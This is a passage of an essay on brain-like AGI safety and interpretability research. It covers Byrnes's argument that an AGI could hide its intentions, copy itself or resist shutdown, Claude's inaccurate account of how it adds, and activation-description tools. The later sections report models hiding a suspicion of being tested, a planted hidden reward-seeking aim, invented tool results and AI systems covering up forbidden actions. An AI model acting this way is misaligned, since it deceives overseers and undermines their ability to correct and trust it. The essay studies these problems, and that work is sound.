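Programmers usually respond to such behavior by switching the system off, changing the reward and trying again. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), Byrnes argues that this will stop working once an AI can foresee it. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an AI that expects its programmers to interfere could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to do this, because most long-term goals are easier to reach for a machine that stays switched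 on and has plenty of money. Researchers therefore expect machines with very different goals to seek both, a tendency they call instrumental convergence.

Such a machine might understand people very well without caring about them. Byrnes imagines watching someone named Ahmed stand in line and get an ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that standing in line leads to ice cream, and perhaps something about what Ahmed wants, but this doesn't make the observer want to fit in or care whether Ahmed is happy. Similarly, a soldier can work out what an enemy is thinking in order to kill him. If Byrnes is right, people could talk to a brain-like AGI easily and follow its explanations, but still be wrong about what it was trying to do.

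He thinks today's LLMs are less likely to deceive people in this way. They mostly imitate human text, and when a person in a text is kind, the kindness usually isn't part of a ruthless scheme. A brain-like AGI would not learn to act by imitation, and would copy someone only when that helped it get something it wanted. Byrnes adds that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may already be reducing this advantage of LLMs, because it rewards success by any means. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much developers continue to rely on imitation.

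Jilk and his colleagues' suggestion about social drives is a possible objection. If an AGI can't develop without these drives, even developers who care only about its abilities will have to build them in. Byrnes replies that high-functioning sociopaths understand language, science and other people, and can carry out elaborate plans. He also cites a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions but is still generally intelligent.

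These cases don't show that intelligence can develop without any social drives. Byrnes thinks sociopaths have some, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. But his warning doesn't require a complete absence of social drives. A machine with only those of a sociopath could be very dangerous, and people who relied on their experience of ordinary colleagues would misjudge it.

### Hawkins and the map on the table

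Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that models the cortex, starts from a similar theory of the brain and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world that "by itself has no goals or values". Byrnes paraphrases him as comparing this model to a map on a table. Hawkins attributes greed and the urge to survive to older parts of the brain, which he isn't trying to copy, so he sees little reason to fear that a machine modelled on the cortex would have them.

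Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would be harmless, but says that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins accepts that a useful AGI will need something to direct it, and its safety will depend on what that is. Leaving out greed isn't enough to make it safe. A machine rewarded for curing a disease might still resist being switched off, because it can't cure anything once it is off.

Hawkins could reply that people might use the cortex-like part like a map, to answer questions rather than to act, which would resemble Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. But in Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem also determines which thoughts a brain keeps and develops, so a cortex without it might not think about anything useful. Hawkins's machine would therefore be safest in a form that could do little of the work people want from AGI.

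### Would it be easier to read?

People could worry less about a machine's hidden motives if they could look inside and find them. Byrnes gives four reasons for not relying on this with a brain-like AGI:

1. Some of what it has learned may be impossible to put into words. A charismatic salesperson uses thousands of small habits that nobody could easily describe.
2. Even if researchers could explain one of its learned concepts with careful study, they would have millions more to explain.
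3. It would keep learning, so their account of its beliefs and desires would go out of date.
4. If they kept pausing it to look again, a less careful competitor could let its own AGI run at full speed and overtake them.

Some people have told Byrnes that a brain-like AGI would be easier to interpret than an LLM. He calls this comparison a "red herring", because researchers would face all four problems either way. He supports interpretability research and objects only to the idea that it makes other safety work unnecessary.

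He is right that being easier to read than an LLM would not make a brain-like AGI safe. But Yamakawa's claim was comparative, and the comparison matters to someone choosing between two designs. Even if neither is easy enough to read, researchers might find a dangerous goal in the easier one that they would miss in the other.

Some features of the brain might make a brain-like AI easier to understand. Mineault and colleagues note that areas of the brain specialize, and that cells with similar roles often lie close together. Artificial networks seem to pack concepts together more densely. Estimates of the share of units in an LLM that stand for a single concept range from 0 to 35%. Researchers could also record every unit of a brain-like program without noise and change any connection, which they can't do with a living brain.

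Complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip that was used in the Apple I and that engineers understand in full, and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience. They treated three games that ran on the chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviors.

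In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to different parts of the brain. Some transistors were essential for only one of the games. But a transistor only contributes to simple operations such as adding two numbers, and one game may happen to rely on an operation that the others don't, so it would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn, although they had no direct role in displaying it. Other methods picked out real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but none explained how the chip processes information. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording could already record everything.

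A microprocessor is a poor model of a brain in some ways. Removing one transistor can stop a program, while a brain loses cells all the time and keeps working. Methods that fail on chips might therefore work better on brains. But neuroscientists can't check their explanations of a brain against a designer's plans, so a mistake like the "Donkey Kong transistor" could go unnoticed. If someone found a "kindness cell" in a brain-like AGI, they would need to know what else the cell did before relying on it.

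People get along without reading one another's brains, but they are not very good at detecting bad intentions. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were mostly judging strangers, and people may do better with those they know. Still, the result suggests that trust works largely because most people don't mean serious harm, rather than because others can tell who does. People could safely extend the same trust to a brain-like AGI only if it also had the motives that make most people fairly harmless.

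### Building in human social drives

Byrnes discusses giving it those motives in *Two paths forward*. One way to make a brain-like AGI safe would be to give it a specific goal, such as designing a better solar cell without causing harm. The other would be to build in something like human social drives:

1. Neuroscientists work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce drives such as sympathy and the wish to be fair.
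2. Engineers edit these drives, perhaps by strengthening compassion and removing the enjoyment of other people's misfortunes.
3. They write the edited drives into the AGI's reward function.
4. They give the AGI experiences in which those drives can develop into good values.

People would trust this AGI without having to know exactly what it wanted, because its motives had developed in much the same way as their own. This is perhaps the best version of Yamakawa's claim, because it covers the machine's aims as well as its way of thinking. It also depends on research into the brain's drives, which Yamakawa's Initiative has given less attention.

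Byrnes guesses that the genome's instructions for compassion and for following norms are equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code. He thinks it is important that those instructions respond to thoughts. A reward based only on observed behavior would be the same for an AI that avoids doing wrong and one that avoids getting caught, but a person can feel guilty about a theft that nobody will ever discover. In his theory, this is possible because learned predictors score each thought. If engineers could copy this arrangement, the AGI's own reward function would do some of what people hope to do with interpretability.

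Raising the machine in a loving family would not be enough without the drives. Some wolves and chimpanzees raised with great affection have gone on to maul people. A child responds to kindness partly because of inborn circuits, and a machine without similar circuits would only learn facts about its family. Even the effects of a good upbringing might not last. Adults who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits, and a brain-like AGI would keep learning long after it left its designers' supervision.

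Copying the drives imperfectly is a more serious risk. Byrnes says researchers could realistically hope to understand perhaps the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behavior. The AGI would also lack a human body and childhood, and it might have ten times as many neurons as a person. Because of these differences, its designers could not rely on human behavior to predict what it would do. They would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral values, and nobody has one.

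It is also unclear whether more intelligence would make the AGI kinder. Byrnes contrasts Emmy Noether, a brilliant mathematician he considers a good person, with William Shockley, a brilliant physicist he despises. He would hesitate to extend any pattern found among people to a machine far more intelligent than all of them.

The editing in the second step could have side effects too. Byrnes thinks compassion and the enjoyment of others' misfortunes come from separate circuits, but other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. Someone who cares deeply about fairness, for example, may also want to punish cheats. And if several companies built such machines, competition could favor selfish machines over generous ones.

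Byrnes is still more hopeful about this approach than about giving an AGI a specific goal. Many people grow up to be kind, but nature has no example of an intelligent creature with a goal that someone else chose for it. He also thinks programmers will have an advantage over evolution, which could shape human desires only indirectly, through the drives that happened to help people reproduce. Programmers can write the drives themselves, although they don't know what to write.

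### A machine that might suffer

If engineers succeeded in copying human drives, they might create something that could suffer. The main evidence that dogs feel pain is that they behave as if they do and have nervous systems like ours. An LLM that says it is in pain may only be repeating what people have written. The same claim from a brain-like AGI would be harder to dismiss, because it might come from the same mechanisms as a person's. Some philosophers would not accept this evidence, because they think consciousness depends on living tissue and not on the computations it performs.

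Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be conscious whatever its motives, even if its designers try to prevent it. He describes the argument that people should avoid making conscious machines until they know much more, and the opposing argument that if AGI does kill everyone, it would be better to leave behind something that can enjoy the world. He says he hasn't thought about this much and has no good answers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* discusses why work against the risks of brain emulation appeals to people who want to reduce suffering.

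Whether or not the machines can suffer, Byrnes thinks many people will come to care about them, especially if they are charming and have expressive faces. This would complicate safety work, because programmers now fix a bad reward function by switching the system off and trying again. With a brain-like AGI, each failed attempt might produce a frightened or lonely creature, and the public might object both to creating it and to switching it off.

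If Yamakawa's brain-based interpretability worked well enough for people to read a machine's pain, that would also be a reason to believe the pain was real. Designers might try to remove the machine's capacity for unpleasant feelings, but sympathy and guilt are partly unpleasant, and nobody knows whether those drives would still work without the unpleasantness.

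## Can people learn to read a machine that thinks differently?

Nobody yet knows how to build sympathy or guilt into a machine. The better people can tell what a machine is thinking and aiming at, the less this matters, and the less it matters whether the machine resembles them. Byrnes doubts that people could keep up with a brain-like AGI that never stopped learning. Nobody has built one, though, and interpretability researchers have been trying for years to read existing AI systems.

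### Addition on a circle

Researchers have had one of their most complete successes with a network that could only add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. They showed it the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, tested it on the rest, and then worked out the method it had learned.

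Clocks use the same kind of addition, modulo 12. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, which most people work out by counting on or by taking 12 away from 14. The network's method, applied to a clock, would go like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle and record its cosine and sine. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 4 is at 120° (cosine −0.5, sine 0.87).
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:
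 cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
 sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y
 These give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which belong to an angle of 60°, or two o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The score is 1 for two o'clock, 0.87 for one and three o'clock, and −1 for eight o'clock, on the opposite side. The highest score wins.

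With 113 numbers around the circle, the right answer's neighbors would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The trained network uses five circles. The numbers from 0 to 112 go around the first circle 14 times, and around the others 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, so if all five count equally, its total is 5. The next number up scores well on only one circle, and its total is about −2.

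Finding wave patterns in a network doesn't prove that it uses them. The "Donkey Kong transistors" in the simulated microprocessor showed how easily a pattern can mislead researchers. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their account in several ways. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. The two identities explained over 90% of the variation in the signals that the last stage reads from those units. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, but removing everything else cut its error (the quantity that training reduces) by 70%. Replacing the activity of the 433 units with only the terms that the identities predict cut the error by 77%. So the formula seems to account for all the useful work, and the rest of the activity was increasing the error.

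Knowing the method also let the researchers see progress that didn't show in the test scores. The network soon memorized its practice sums but did badly on new ones until roughly its 10,000th pass through the practice set, when it suddenly improved. Inside the network, the circle method had been growing steadily since about the 1,400th pass. If a dangerous ability could develop in the same way, people would have a good reason to look inside a machine whose behavior hadn't changed.

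### When the reader has the wrong tool

Few people would think of adding with cosines, but cosines were familiar to the researchers, so once they saw waves, they knew which mathematics to try. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked much harder to read because their activity seemed to mix every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the researchers' tool, which suited addition but not multiplication.

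Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

You can multiply 2 by 6, keeping only remainders after division by 7, by adding exponents. The remainders of 3² and 3³ are 2 and 6, so the answer is the remainder of 3⁵, which is 5, the same as the remainder of 12. If you arrange the numbers by exponent, the network's activity reduces to a few clean waves, and it turns out to multiply by adding these exponents.

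So a machine can look alien simply because people have arranged the evidence badly. But mathematicians had known about these exponents for two centuries, and a superintelligence might rely on a concept nobody has thought of yet.

Decoding one network may not help much with the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different methods of addition just by changing the training settings, even though each network had only one small task. The paper argues, however, that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies these methods.

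### Asking Claude how it adds

An LLM can talk, so asking it how it thinks would be much less work. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by tracing what happens inside one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is in the low nineties, and the other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95.

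When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach that method, and Claude presumably learned to describe it from text that people wrote. But it learned to add by getting answers right, and nothing in its training made its description match the method it used.

Claude's explanation was useful because anyone who followed it could confirm that the answer is 95. But it was wrong about what had happened inside the model, and readers couldn't tell this from the wording. This is a serious weakness for questions about a machine's aims, because people can't check those answers by hand.

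People also have some trouble explaining their own thinking. A fluent reader can't tell you how she recognizes a word, and someone who has just bought a car may sincerely give the wrong reason for choosing it. A brain-like AI that learned to talk about itself as people do might be no more reliable than Claude at explaining how it thinks.

Tracing the model's activity gave a better answer than asking the model. But Anthropic said that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model by today's standards.

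### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero has no language, so people cannot ask it how it thinks, but it is a good test of whether they can learn from a pure problem-solver.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2021 that AlphaZero quickly picked up many human chess concepts during training and then reinvented much of human opening theory, as Nanda and colleagues mention. This counts against Yamakawa's fourth premise, at least for chess. But McGrath's team was looking for concepts that people already had, while *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for ones they lacked.

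1. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had compared a good line of play with a worse one, and recorded the network's internal activity along both.
2. They looked for a pattern v that was more strongly present along the better line. If z⁺ is the activity along the better line and z⁻ the activity along the worse one, the condition is v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻, where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. From the patterns that met this condition, they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which removes irrelevant detail.
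3. They tested whether the concept could be taught, by training another network that didn't know it on a few examples. They kept it only if that network then did better at choosing AlphaZero's moves.
4. They compared AlphaZero's activity on its own games with its activity on human games, and kept only concepts containing something that the human games lacked.
5. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

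In one puzzle, White is attacking on the side of the board where the black king stands, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The researchers think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies an idea, because it never learned human players' rules of thumb about which ideas suit which positions.

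The study had only four players, and comparing their results before and after can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Some of it may have come from getting used to puzzles where the natural move is wrong. The filters also removed any concept that another network couldn't learn easily, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb. And the players were among the best in the world. In most fields where people might want to learn from a machine, they will be further behind it than these players were behind AlphaZero.

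Still, the result is good evidence that a machine trained without human examples can produce ideas that are new to experts and that experts can learn. It is less relevant to whether people can work out a machine's aims, because AlphaZero's aim was never in doubt. Its developers had rewarded it only for the results of its games.

### Words for what machines notice

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without naming them. Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and her coauthors John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos think names will be necessary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), they argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words can't fully describe a machine's concepts. They propose coining new ones. English speakers gained a word for a taste when they borrowed "umami" from Japanese, and they can now ask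 for that taste by name.

A good new word has to be general enough to use again, unlike a word for the exact state of a network on one occasion, and specific enough to be informative, unlike a word for "something about chess".

To show that this could work, they added new words to an LLM's vocabulary. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word, using examples of the behavior it should stand for, and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word made the model give longer answers and another made its answers more varied. However, people already understand length and variety, so the experiments didn't show that new words can teach people a machine's concepts, which the proposal also requires.

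A word for a concept also isn't enough if people don't know how the machine uses the concept, as with Benson-Tilsen's "coffee cup" label. The grandmasters learned how AlphaZero used each idea by seeing what it did in several positions.

### Turning activity into sentences

The newest tools use existing words, and an LLM writes them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic now uses to check its models before release. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. The tool translates it into a few short paragraphs of English, using two modified copies of the model:

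1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers.
3. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the recovered numbers are to the real ones, and the reconstructor trains to recover them better.

The researchers measure success as

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average)

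If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the share explained is 0.7. Their tools reached between 0.6 and 0.8. This training does not reward readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. Without this step, the verbalizer produced nonsense.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man grabbing a carrot. The description of the model's activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line, and the model ended the couplet with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and shifted the model's activity by the difference between the two outputs. The couplet then ended in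 "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So the description contained information about something that affected what the model wrote next, though the edit often failed or produced odd lines.

The tool can also reveal things that a model doesn't mention. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 16 safety and ability tests. On ten of them, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote down this suspicion. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the tool flagged only two, and both were about designing tests.

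In the most relevant experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. The model did whatever it believed would earn a high score from the program that graded its answers, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed this. Agents with the new tool could identify the motive without seeing the model's training data, which agents could not reliably do with earlier tools. Yamakawa's critics would want this kind of understanding of any machine, brain-like or not. But the motive had been planted, and whoever graded the agents knew what to look for. Also, when the tool read a later layer of the model, its output included the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

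### How often are the sentences wrong?

The descriptions contain false statements "at a substantial rate", and further training doesn't reduce that rate. For a text about Korean history, for example, the tool named a historical source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared at neighboring words. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because there is nothing similar to check a claim about the model's thinking against.

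*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such tools miss. Its method first recovers the text behind an activation, then has a separate model answer questions about that text. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier tool, and up to 9.3 points more of the detail.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) mainly examined whether the descriptions help people investigate a model. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tests where they knew the answer.

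In one test, the model had to guess facts such as the native language of an essay's author. It usually guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the essay. The activity therefore contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly, much as Claude couldn't report how it adds.

Another test gave the model office tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. Sometimes the model invented a result and didn't admit it. The descriptions could reveal this with phrases such as "mock license records", and only about 1% of descriptions of honest transcripts raised a false alarm. The descriptions didn't reveal every invention, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that a model is being honest.

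The results were less encouraging for predicting what a model would do in different circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tried to tell from the descriptions whether the hint had caused its mistake. Improving the tool didn't help with this. They also cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in which several tools of this kind did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behavior. Yet people most need to know how a machine will act in a situation they haven't seen, and Benson-Tilsen expected this to be the hard part with an unfamiliar mind.

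Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding accuracy during a short final stage of training. When they rewarded it from the beginning, the descriptions became vague instead, and vague descriptions make few mistakes that can be checked.

A deeper problem is that the tool's training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can let the reconstructor recover the right numbers even if the description is wrong about what those numbers do. If someone at a party tells you that the woman drinking champagne is a judge, you may find the right woman even though her glass contains apple juice. Šekrst and Geld compare this to written reasoning that doesn't match how a model reached its answer, and to people's mistaken accounts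 of their own motives. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately, instead of relying on how well the whole description performs. Even this shows only whether a claim is true of the activation, not whether the model goes on to use that information.

The rabbit experiment partly answers the objection, because changing the description changed the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those by other methods. In one case, they asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculator tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a second method, which traces how internal features influence the output, confirmed this. Checking a description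 this way gives people a reason to believe it, though it takes much more effort than reading alone.

### Large models

Nanda and colleagues warned in 2023 that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that larger models do much harder tasks with more and bigger mechanisms. By the end of 2026, complete decoding was no longer the leading teams' main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term plan to fully understand how its models work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and six other members of that team call it a pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

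Neither team has concluded that large models are unreadable. Lindsey gives urgent practical reasons for the change. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the systems were thinking at the time. The systems' written reasoning is also becoming less informative, so people need these tools more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

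The tools are also improving. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a better version of the "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The lens uses measurements of how small changes in the model's internal activity would affect later stages. The new version discards the noisiest measurements and more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. They ask readers to treat this as an early result.

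Describing a single activation also takes about 500 tokens, or pieces of text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An AI agent can produce far more than that in a day. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped detect invented results, which leave traces throughout the false passage, but made it harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

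A model may also be unable to describe some of the information it contains. For example, a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger may be unable to describe that trigger, even when other methods can detect it. The descriptions also don't reveal what algorithm a model is using. Researchers using a tool like this might learn that the network in Nanda's experiment was adding two numbers, but they would not discover the circles.

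These tools depend heavily on LLMs having learned from human text. The verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes, so it starts with the model's concepts and a command of English. AlphaZero has no English, and a brain-like AI would have none until it learned to speak. To get similar descriptions of AlphaZero, researchers would have to connect it to a separate LLM and probably start the training with commentary that people or other LLMs wrote about its games. The descriptions would tend to favor ideas that chess players already have, and could miss the unfamiliar ones that made AlphaZero worth studying.
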